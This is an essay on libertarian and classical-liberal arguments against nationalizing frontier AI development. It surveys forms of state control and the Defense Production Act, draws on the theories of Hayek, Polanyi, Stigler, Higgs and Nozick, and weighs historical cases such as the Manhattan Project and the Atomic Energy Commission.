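# Libertarian and classical-liberal objections to nationalizing frontier AI development

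## What nationalizing frontier AI would mean

Nationalizing an industry means bringing it under state ownership or control. Since 2023, some officials, politicians and writers have proposed some form of nationalization for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Libertarians and classical liberals oppose these proposals, with arguments that mostly go back to the twentieth-century debate over economic planning.

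Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company trains such a system by running enormous amounts of text and other data through specialized chips while software adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training. Several of the leading companies say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Nobody knows how soon either will arrive, and much of the case for state control depends on the timing.

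Only a handful of firms can build frontier AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier development. Cost and secrecy narrow the field further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that computing clusters would come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He added that laboratories now keep secret the methods they used to publish, and he expected two or three leading players. A government that wanted control would therefore have only a few companies to deal with, which is part of why nationalization is conceivable.

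### Six degrees of control

Most of what people have proposed fits one of six arrangements, running from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | Who decides what gets built | Who bears the losses | Who can refuse an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government as customer | The company | Shareholders | The company, which loses the sale |
| Regulation | The company, within legal limits | Shareholders | Nobody, if the rule is lawful; the company can sue or drop the activity |
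| Compulsory contracts | The government for its own orders, the company for the rest | Mostly shareholders, though the government pays for what it orders | The company, but only on grounds that the regulations or a court will accept |
| Minority shareholding or golden share | Management, subject to the state's votes or vetoes | Shareholders, now including taxpayers | Management can refuse a request but cannot override a veto |
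| Merged public-private project | Joint leadership under government direction | Mostly taxpayers | The firms before they join; afterwards only individuals, by resigning |
| Full ownership with a ban on rivals | The government | Taxpayers | Only individuals, by resigning, with no rival developer to go to |

Governments get most of their technology, including technology that armies cannot do without, by buying it as customers. Maxwell Tabarrok, replying to Aschenbrenner in *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, gives electricity, steel, explosives and computing as examples. Every tank depends on electricity, but the government is just one buyer of it, and often not the largest.

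Regulation ranges from requiring companies to report large training runs to requiring a license, or advance approval for each run, which lets the regulator stop a model before it exists. The United States was near the mild end of this range in mid-2026. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a presidential order that June rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day arrangement under which companies could let the government examine new models before release.

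The third row of the table depends on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US president give orders to a private company without the government owning any of it. Congress passed it in September 1950 for the Korean War. The act began with seven titles, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony given to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Congressional Research Service. The title that let the president requisition property lapsed in June 1953, and three titles remain. Title I covers compulsory orders. Title III lets the government lend to producers, subsidize them or promise to buy from them. Title VII, among other things, lets it obtain information from companies.

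Under Title I, a cabinet secretary first determines in writing that a program is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." An agency then puts a priority rating and a delivery date on a contract or purchase order, and the supplier must accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, with some exemptions allowed by regulation. The government can also give priority to a contract between two private firms, such as a prime contractor and its subcontractor. The same section also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities," which in practice means deciding who gets scarce supplies. Levin's examples come from civilian emergencies: a $489.4 million order to General Motors for 30,000 ventilators in April 2020, and 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the hurricanes of 2017.

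The law is this broad because Congress kept widening its definition of national defense. In 1950 the term covered the armed forces, atomic energy and related government work. Later amendments added energy production, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security. In October 2026 the Trump administration invoked the act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Most of the act expires unless renewed, which gives Congress a regular chance to restrict it. In *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November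 2025.

It is unsettled how much power the Defense Production Act gives the government over AI companies. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report safety-test results, and in February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. Title I clearly requires a company to accept and perform a contract, but it is much less clear that it requires a company to change its product first.

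A government can also hold shares in a company, which may give it a financial return, control, or both. Non-voting shares give it a return but no say in decisions. A golden share may carry little or no money, but it lets the government veto certain company decisions. Washington has tried both kinds. It took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, as Mint reported in *‘Maybe I should do it’*, and it holds a golden share in U.S. Steel. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that the administration has already used that share to make the company keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open at its own expense.

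In a merged project, the firms would keep some private form but work as one organization under government direction. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the AI laboratories, the large cloud providers and the government, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars and a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and the researchers to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an international version to his staff. The large laboratories would join, or work under, a body modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, and that body would supply models to its member countries.

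A ban on rivals matters as much as full government ownership. The US government held a majority of General Motors after the 2009 bailout, and Ford went on selling cars. A state-owned AI laboratory could likewise have private competitors. To create a monopoly, the government would have to stop everyone else from training frontier models, much as it forbids private companies to possess a finished nuclear weapon. It might be able to do this without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president could in theory use the allocation power in the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing capacity to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

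### One word for different proposals

Hard nationalization means the state takes ownership of AI developers, or builds frontier AI itself and bars others from doing so. Soft nationalization means the firm stays nominally private, but the state gains control or a claim on profits through shares, contracts, vetoes or emergency powers. Ordinary government purchases and regulation don't count as either form of nationalization.

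Some draw the lines differently. Cheng and Katzke's post *Soft Nationalization*, which did much to define the softer term, lists thirteen groups of policy tools under it, from reporting requirements to a complete buyout. A commenter objected that most American industries are heavily regulated, yet nobody says the state has nationalized them, even softly. A co-author agreed that the label fits many of the individual tools badly. The commenter also worried, rightly it seems, that people who would accept some monitoring may reject it if it is described as a kind of nationalization.

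Loose use of the word "nationalization" harms the debate. Aschenbrenner says his project need not be "literal nationalization." He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and notes that for a weapon of mass destruction it would be "unprecedentedly privatized." Tabarrok nevertheless reads him as predicting the nationalization of an entire industrial base. Both descriptions are fair, because the shares might stay in private hands while the government would still decide what the laboratories build and who may see it.

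Other writers extend the term in the opposite direction. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies and national-security vetoes as nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun." One of his examples is OpenAI's reported discussion of giving the government 5 percent of the company. R Street also classes equity stakes as soft nationalization. The term therefore covers both a project that the government might fully direct without owning any of it and a 5 percent stake that might give it no control.

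Politicians can use the gap between the two definitions of nationalization. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that in October 2026 President Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies but said he might consider investment deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel. The article is a short Benzinga item and weak evidence of Trump's exact words. If it is accurate, Trump contradicted himself under R Street's definition but not under the traditional one.

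The Cairo Review article suggests that it is better to ask who has custody of a model, who can release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. These questions also show which arguments apply to which proposal. The objection that officials lack the knowledge to direct research is serious for a merged project but barely applies to a non-voting 5 percent stake, where the worry is that a government that profits from a company will treat it leniently. Aschenbrenner's argument is similarly limited, because the need to protect model weights from foreign spies doesn't justify having the Treasury collect dividends.

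### The critics and their case

Libertarians hold that the state should do little beyond protecting people's rights to their safety, property and contracts. Classical liberals also accept a limited government, bound by general laws, that supplies some public goods. Except for the anarchists among them, both groups consider national defense a proper job of government, so they can't dismiss an argument for nationalizing frontier AI based on security as easily as one based on sharing the profits.

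The main voices in this dispute are:

- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who defends "permissionless innovation," the freedom to try new things without asking officials first.
- Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, who wants free markets together with a capable state and so stands nearer to the classical liberals.
- Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics, who thinks the government can get what it needs from AI as a customer.
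- Scholars at the Cato Institute, among them Colin Grabow and Jennifer Huddleston; the Cato Institute says Huddleston regards the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic as an overstep by the executive branch.
- *Reason*, a libertarian magazine whose motto is "free minds and free markets."

The technology industry is distinct from the libertarians, though their interests partly overlap. AI companies have obvious reasons to resist a takeover, but some are willing to bargain with the state. Altman suggested that leading AI firms each give 5 percent of their equity to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Kalash thinks a small public stake could serve such firms as political insurance. The industry is also divided over rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been setting up a joint standards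 body, Inc. Russia reports, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argue that such rules mainly protect incumbents. Libertarians make the same argument, but Zuckerberg and Huang have business interests to protect.

The critics make four main objections:

1. Control of frontier AI would hand the government a means of surveillance, censorship and coercion that courts and voters would struggle to restrain.
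2. A central authority cannot gather the scattered knowledge that competing firms turn up by trial and error, so discovery would slow down.
3. Once officials own or direct the research, politics will decide which projects get money and what the models may say.
4. The favored companies would bend the arrangement to their own benefit and use it to keep out competitors, a pattern economists call regulatory capture.

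The security argument against these four objections is that advanced AI will be so decisive a weapon, and so easy to steal or misuse, that only the state can safely hold it. Aschenbrenner accepts much of what the critics say about government, including its poor incentives, and says he would almost never favor heavy state involvement in industry. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks the alternative is superintelligence in the hands of startups that cannot protect it. If he is right about that, the state might have to take control even if all four objections are true.

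## The classical-liberal theory of state control, 1944 to 1987

Libertarians who object to nationalizing frontier AI mostly draw on theories that economists and philosophers developed between 1944 and 1987. Thierer, for example, cites the economists Friedrich Hayek and Alfred Kahn. The original works deal with planned economies, university departments, electric utilities and wartime governments, and some of their arguments apply to an AI laboratory much better than others.

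### What a planner cannot know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against a view common among educated people in the 1940s, that experts in a central office could run an economy better than competing businesses could. He thought its supporters had misunderstood the problem. Allocating resources would be a matter of calculation if one mind knew every resource, technique and want, but no mind does. Much of the knowledge that matters is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle, a warehouse has surplus stock, or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. People can use such knowledge only if they make the decision themselves or cooperate with whoever does. Reporting it to a central board doesn't help much, because the board works from statistics that lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be the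 ones that matter.

People on the spot also need some idea of what is happening elsewhere, and they get it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economize or look for substitutes, though hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce. Hayek concludes that many planners linked by prices will use more of the existing knowledge than a single planner could, an argument known as the knowledge problem.

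In his 1945 essay, Hayek concedes that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. Training a frontier model is largely a job for scientists and engineers, so on a strict reading of the essay, the knowledge problem applies less to building the model than to finding out which hospital, law firm or machine shop could use it, and for what.

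Hayek made a broader claim in a 1968 lecture, later translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He points out that people hold contests because they don't know who will win. Market competition likewise reveals facts that would otherwise stay unknown, including which goods are worth making at all. Much of what individuals contribute is a knack for spotting opportunities, which they couldn't write down for a government agency. In an organization under one management, by contrast, only the managers' knowledge affects the decisions.

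A government AGI project would be such an organization. If Hayek is right, it would pursue the approaches its leaders already believed in and never hear of one that an outsider would have backed at his own risk. If it also had a monopoly, nobody would be ready to step in when it failed. Hayek's argument would be weaker if a single project kept discovering new methods as fast as competing firms had, or if progress at the frontier turned out to need only more chips and data applied to a known method, which would leave little for competition to discover.

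This test would be hard to run. Hayek himself says that nobody can verify the theory in the cases where it is interesting, because nobody knows what there was to find. At most, people can compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Replacing a few AI companies with one project is also a much smaller change than replacing a market economy with a planned one. Each company already plans its research centrally, and a merged project could still buy chips and hire staff at market prices.

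Hayek thought central planning impossible, and his reason would apply even to an AGI planner. In the 1968 lecture he granted that society could produce more if someone could enter all the knowledge that anyone has, or could acquire, into a central computer, but he doubted that anyone could. A more powerful computer doesn't remove that doubt, since people cannot report a skill they can't describe or a preference they have never had to act on.

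### Why scientists need to see each other's work

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who taught at Manchester, disputed the point that Hayek had conceded. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi 1962) claims that no committee of experts can direct science either. Its main illustration is a team trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the helpers work alone, each with a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together. If each has a complete set instead, the team will do little better than its best member. The fast method is for everyone to work on one puzzle in full view of the others, so that whenever one helper places a piece, someone else can see the next move. Putting one person in charge would ruin this, because the helpers would stop using their own judgment and the team would be only as good as its director.

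Polanyi says scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading published results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Nobody can plan the sequence because nobody knows what it will lead to. On a BBC program in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later, and Einstein could hardly have been aiming at it when he began his work fifty years earlier. Polanyi concludes that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill." But his example can also support the case for state direction, because although undirected physicists supplied the theory, a secret state project was already building the bomb at the time of the broadcast.

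Polanyi objects to the state directing research, but not to the state funding it. He says it makes no difference whether grants come from public or private sources, as long as scientists' own opinion of merit decides who gets them. Government funding for open AI research in universities would satisfy him, but Aschenbrenner's project, with its secure site and monitored staff, would not.

The private laboratories don't meet Polanyi's standard either. If they keep their methods secret, as Aschenbrenner reports, they resemble the helpers with duplicate sets of puzzle pieces. A merger might even be an improvement if it let researchers from rival companies read each other's results and choose their own problems. Critics who use Polanyi against a state project therefore have to explain why commercial secrecy does less harm than official secrecy. One possible answer is that employees of private companies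 can quit and take what they know to a competitor.

Polanyi's argument may also leave out much of AI development. He says he has set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories. According to Fehér, a commentator on his philosophy, Polanyi distinguished pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which serves practical purposes. Most work on frontier models is applied in this sense, though it relies on ideas from open research. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating.

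Polanyi's evidence against central coordination is fairly thin. In 1945 a British funding body asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects worth supporting. Its committees produced lists so vague that the proposal's signatory called them "rather disappointing," and universities almost entirely ignored them. Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do unprompted. But the committees had no power to direct research, so their failure is weak evidence about how a project with a huge budget and a clear goal would perform.

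If the theory extends to AI, a centrally directed project should be good at scaling up known methods but poor at inventing new ones, and its shortage of new ideas should get worse as it uses up what outsiders have published. A closed, centrally directed laboratory that made a long run of fundamental discoveries would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Power that no private owner has

Hayek thought planners would be dangerous even if they somehow knew enough. *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) argues that directing a whole economy by one plan means ranking all of everyone's needs against one another. No society has agreed on such a ranking. A legislature can't vote on so many choices, so it hands them to a board of experts with wide discretion. People then live under the board's decisions instead of general rules they could have known in advance.

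The board also has a kind of power that nobody had before. A worker who falls out with one employer can go to another while property is divided among many owners, but not once a single body controls all the jobs and materials. Hayek therefore says in *The Road to Serfdom* that concentrating power in the service of one plan leaves it "infinitely heightened" rather than simply transferred. He concludes that central planning will destroy personal freedom even if the planners are sincere democrats.

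*The Road to Serfdom* argues against planning the whole economy, and nationalizing one industry is a much smaller step. Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways soon after the book appeared and went on holding free elections. Hayek writes that where a monopoly is unavoidable, state ownership might be the best way to control it "if only a single industry were in question." Where there are several such industries, he would rather leave them in separate private hands, with the state strictly controlling their prices.

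AGI would not be a single industry in this sense, because by definition it could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A government with the only AGI could set the terms on which any employer, newspaper or opposition party got such work done, which comes close to the power Hayek feared. His objection therefore gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, and so does the security case for a government project. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology have less reason to accept either argument, although a government can abuse ordinary technology too.

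Hayek's work does not support a private monopoly on superintelligence. He writes that a state that lets enormous concentrations of power grow up cannot safely leave them entirely in private control, and he would try to prevent the monopoly or regulate it. But he was fairly relaxed about private monopolies, which he thought were seldom complete and seldom lasted. State monopolies worried him more, because the government protects them from competitors and treats criticism of them as criticism of itself. Whether he would have been as relaxed about AI depends on whether the first company to build superintelligence could shut out everyone else.

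The theory implies that officials running a government AGI project would find uses for it beyond its original purpose, hide its failures and turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. The best counterexample would be a state that kept exclusive control of a decisive technology for decades while courts and legislators could still expose its mistakes and replace its managers. Advocates of state control can cite nuclear weapons, but the comparison is imperfect because warheads are of little use for governing a country's own citizens, whereas a government could use an AI system to read their mail.

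### Why small groups beat large ones

Hayek worried mostly about what the state would do to everyone else, while George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how businesses benefit from the state. According to ProMarket (2022), his research with Claire Friedland on electric utilities found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. His central claim in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This is the classic statement of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

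The argument starts from the government's power to prohibit, compel, tax and subsidize, which can make a firm rich or ruin it. A firm with a lot to gain from one of these decisions will work harder to influence it than people who would each lose a little. Suppose a proposed rule would bring one firm $100 million and cost 100 million people $2 each. The public would lose $200 million, leaving the country $100 million worse off overall, but the firm would still gain by spending anything less than $100 million to get the rule passed.

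Each of the losers has only $2 at stake, too little to justify the time it takes to learn that the rule exists. A $2 donation to a campaign against it will almost certainly not change the result, and each loser benefits from other people's donations whether or not she gives. If one person in a hundred donates $2, the opponents raise $2 million. If the firm spends $5 million on lobbying, it outspends them even though their total stake is twice as large as its own. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman described the model in 1993 as one of cohesive minorities taxing diffuse majorities.

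Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's idea into a formal model and showed that the costs of using politics limit both the size of the winning group and its gains. If the rule in the example cost each person $200 instead of $2, more people would notice and politicians would have a reason to oppose it. A rule that ruined another large company would face an opponent as well organized as the firm that wanted it.

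Stigler's theory suggests that the leading AI companies would help design a government AGI project and would get subsidies, guaranteed purchases and, most valuable, a legal ban on competitors. Taxpayers would pay for these favors, and companies not yet founded, which can't lobby, would be shut out. The theory would look weak if a government imposed the project over the united opposition of the leading companies and left their owners poorer. One such case wouldn't refute it, because Stigler allows that regulation is sometimes forced on an industry. The theory also covers government favors other than nationalization, such as licensing and safety rules, which can serve incumbents too. Full state ownership would at least remove the shareholders, though contractors and the project's staff would still have plenty to lobby for.

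Critics who cite both Hayek and Stigler have to say who they think would control the project. If the companies captured it, the state would not hold the power that Hayek feared. *The Road to Serfdom* offers one way to combine the two arguments, which is that companies may capture the project first and become subordinate to the state later. Hayek says that German industrialists who organized monopolies with state help expected to run them, and for a while they did. Then they discovered that they had only whatever power and income the government would allow them.

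### After the emergency

A government would probably create an AGI project in response to some emergency, and might promise to give up its new powers afterwards. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave libertarians their main reason to doubt such promises. According to the free-market economics site Econlib, he argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new powers. Much of this ended when the crisis did, but government never shrank to its earlier level, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet effect.

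The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside the government, who pursue their own objectives at every stage of a crisis. Budgets are a poor measure of the ratchet's effects. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, stresses that he cared about the government's power to coerce, which often barely shows up in economic statistics.

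The Defense Production Act fits the pattern closely. Some of its Korean War powers lapsed, but the rest have lasted more than seventy years beyond the war and now extend well beyond the military.

It is harder to prove that crises caused the overall growth. The Independent Institute says in its summary of the book that, by conventional measures, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Voters might have wanted much of that growth anyway, in which case the crises would only have affected its timing. Higgs also does not claim that a crisis is enough by itself to make government grow. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research group at the Mercatus Center, his theory gives a large role to the ideology of the time, which can either check the government or encourage it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a healthier ideology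 could explain why a government gave back all the powers it took in a crisis.

For AI, the ratchet implies that a government would eventually relax its emergency controls but keep some of its authority over chips, researchers and publication. It would count against the ratchet if a government took over AI laboratories in a crisis and then returned them to their owners, repealed the special laws and closed the new agencies.

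### The defense exception

These theories belong to a tradition that makes a large exception for defense. Adam Smith made it in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) for the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of Britain's shipping trade for British vessels. He thought the acts made the country poorer but approved of them because they maintained the supply of ships and sailors for war. Defense, he wrote, "is of much more importance than opulence." He also thought it might be reasonable to tax other industries to support domestic makers of gunpowder and sailcloth. The ships and factories stayed in private hands, however, so his examples support restricting or subsidizing a strategic industry but not nationalizing it.

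Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defense of libertarianism, goes further. Nozick allows only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. To show how it could arise without violating anyone's rights, he imagines people without a government who hire agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate the territory. It forbids non-clients to enforce their rights against its clients by methods it considers too risky, and it compensates them for what they lose. It now has a near-monopoly of force, and Nozick counts it as a legitimate state.

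Advocates of a government project can build on this. The state may rightly keep the means of mass violence out of private hands, and if the security premise is true, AGI is one of those means, so the state may keep it out of private hands too. A libertarian who accepts both premises can't rebut this by arguing that competition would produce better AI, just as the prospect of better designs wouldn't justify private ownership of nuclear warheads. Smith had already accepted that defense may be worth some loss of wealth. The security premise is therefore the hardest case for these critics, because if it is true, their own theory may justify state control of AGI.

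The simplest reply for opponents of nationalization is that AGI is not a weapon in the relevant sense. Tabarrok argues that armies also depend on steel and electricity. Opponents can also argue that Hayek's and Polanyi's theories apply to military strength. If central direction slows discovery, a country that nationalizes its AI laboratories could fall behind an enemy, and Smith's ranking would then count against nationalization.

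A third reply concerns how long state control would last. In the condensation of *The Road to Serfdom* that *Reader's Digest* printed in April 1945, Hayek calls it sensible to sacrifice freedom temporarily, as in wartime, to make it more secure later, but quite another thing to sacrifice it permanently. Polanyi likewise accepts that scientists may devote themselves to public tasks in an emergency, though he imagines them doing so willingly. Hayek's wartime exception fits AGI poorly, if at all. The knowledge of how to build AGI would not disappear when a war ended, so a state that took control because AGI is dangerous might never have a reason to give up that control.

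Nozick's argument may justify a government in forbidding private companies to build AGI, provided that it compensates them, but a ban doesn't require the government to build AGI itself. To justify a government AGI project, advocates of nationalization also need to claim that a hostile country will build AGI if their own does not.

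## The first calls to nationalize AI and the argument from history, 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year several writers had asked whether private companies should own such systems. Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, argued in a 2023 essay for Politico that the United States should nationalize key parts of AI and create a "Humane AI Commission." According to Ufberg in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Jennings loosely modeled his proposal on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that controlled much of American nuclear power in its early days.

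Jennings thinks people misjudge AI because they compare it with familiar technologies. He regards it as radically new, as the atomic bomb once was, and too powerful to leave to the commercial incentives of a few laboratories. Alexander Hartley, whose Boston Review essay Tanglao (2024) quotes in *To Whom Does the World Belong*, also found the comparison attractive because President Truman, in creating the AEC in 1946, gave nuclear power to an arm of government fairly well insulated from day-to-day politics. That insulation partly answers the fear of handing AI to whoever is president.

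Most other proposals of the time were milder. Politico's *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* called for a national effort because a superintelligent machine might turn against its creators. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) made the case for "public AI," in which the government would invest in its own models and computing facilities. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* also favored public investment, but warned that Americans would be unlikely to accept state control of private firms. In Newsweek, the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan discussed nationalization as a way to protect workers and capitalism from automation. Hot Air's *Don't Nationalize AI. Find a Way to Defeat It* (2024) supported both aims but opposed nationalization.

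Ufberg reports that by June 2026 Jennings no longer wanted the government to operate AI companies and instead preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration, with experts reviewing the most powerful models before their private owners could release them. The historical case against state ownership therefore has little bearing on his current position, though it still applies to his 2023 proposal.

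### Erwin's reply

James Erwin made that case in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion article for The Hill. He doesn't name Jennings, but he attacks the same model. Erwin was a federal affairs manager at Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative anti-tax group, so he isn't a libertarian spokesman, but libertarians and free-market writers use the same argument. The R Street Institute was still making a version of it in 2026.

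According to Erwin, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants, laboratories, equipment and staff that the government had assembled to build the atomic bomb, then put weapons ahead of electricity. He thinks civilian nuclear power could otherwise have cut the price of electricity to almost nothing over time. The commission also tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it. By the 1970s, it had discredited nuclear energy so badly that the government abolished the commission.

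Erwin also says the Defense Department delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting access to ARPANET, the computer network that preceded it. His employer, Americans for Tax Reform, stretched this to "decades" for the internet and nuclear energy together when it promoted his article. He also cites the case of Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, who spent public money on a flying machine that crashed into the Potomac in 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew a plane they had paid for with $2,000 of their own money.

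The Langley story is a good argument for competition but a poor one against government funding. The government paid for one attempt and left everyone else free to make their own, so its mistake cost some money but delayed nobody. If it had banned private flying machines, the same mistake might have delayed aviation by years.

A government can pay for research, buy a finished product from a contractor, or forbid anyone else to do the work. It can also combine these, as the U.S. government did with the atomic bomb. Erwin does not distinguish among them, and neither do advocates who cite the government's great successes. The Liberty Pear's *Nationalize AI*, a series of blog posts, treats centralization as the defining feature of Apollo and the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI needs it too.

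| Case | What the government did | Could others compete? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone takeover, 1918–1919 | Took control of private companies | Hardly; officials promoted mergers | Higher rates, a loss, return to the owners |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Owned the plants and hired contractors to run them | No | A bomb in about three years |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–1975 | Owned the reactors at first, licensed private ones later | Not before 1954 | A large arsenal; a disputed record on electricity |
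| Apollo, 1961–1972 | Bought spacecraft from contractors | Legally yes, but nobody could afford to | A moon landing in eight years |
| ARPANET, 1969–1990 | Funded research and hired a contractor | Yes | The technical basis of the internet |
| GPS, from 1973 | Bought satellites and ran them | Yes | A free signal with thousands of private uses |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Funded and directed one line of research | Yes | Working machines that few people wanted |

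### The bomb and the power station

The US Army took charge of the bomb program in the summer of 1942 and exploded the first device on July 16, 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. The government held a complete monopoly, but it hired companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run many of the facilities.

The Manhattan Project avoided Hayek's objection to single projects, at least in part, by funding several methods at once. It enriched uranium in three different ways and also built reactors to make plutonium. When the scientists found in 1944 that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, they reorganized the Los Alamos laboratory around another. A central project can evidently pursue several approaches if it has almost unlimited money and everyone agrees on the goal. The physicists also started with a great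 advantage, because scientists doing open research had already discovered nuclear fission.

The project was much worse at keeping its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and other spies passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, despite guarded sites and censored mail. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. American forecasts of a Soviet bomb had ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon*, and Truman's announcement in September shocked almost everyone. The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so they probably saved it two or three years. The leaks count against the assumption that state control brings security. They don't show that a private company would have done better, and DuPont would have been an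 easy target on its own.

The Manhattan Project continued after the war as the Atomic Energy Commission, which became the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1974 and part of the Department of Energy three years later, as Poneman (2024) recounts in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. This is close to what Higgs's ratchet would predict. Poneman thinks the comparison between AI and fission breaks down quickly, but he sees some use for the surviving institutions in dealing with AI.

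Erwin is right that the AEC put weapons first, and the law gave private industry little chance to pursue other priorities. With minor exceptions, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let only the government own reactors and their fuel. Congress did not let companies own reactors under license until 1954. In the meantime, the commission built up the arsenal and supported the navy's submarine reactors.

It is much harder to show that this held back civilian power. Workers began the first American commercial-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, in 1954 and finished it in 1957. The AEC owned the reactor, and a private utility ran the plant. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Will America Finally Let Itself Build Nuclear Plants* (2026) calls it the first civilian power reactor in the world, although the Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954 and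 Britain had opened Calder Hall in 1956. Both were also state projects. No country shows what private companies would have done if the government had left them alone. American companies were hesitant even after 1954 and wanted protection from the cost of an accident, and Congress capped their liability in 1957.

Utilities had ordered nearly all of today's nuclear plants before the AEC closed, though Erwin also credits its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with correcting course and allowing most of them. Other critics of government blame the NRC instead. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the paperwork to approve the reactor design for the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, longer than building Shippingport. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames regulation for a ninefold rise in costs,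 though it takes its figures from a Substack newsletter. If these writers are right, nuclear power stalled because of how the government regulated private plants. That may be a good argument against licensing AI, but it isn't evidence about nationalizing it. In 1954 the AEC's own chairman, Lewis Strauss, made a similar forecast of electricity at almost no cost, which left out the expense of building the plants.

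Erwin's argument is stronger when applied to reactor design. The navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water because it suited submarines, and Shippingport used the same technology. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead locked the civilian industry into a design that may not have been the best for making electricity. Hayek would have recognized the problem, because the central authority picked a method for its own purpose and nobody had much chance to find out whether another would have served the public better.

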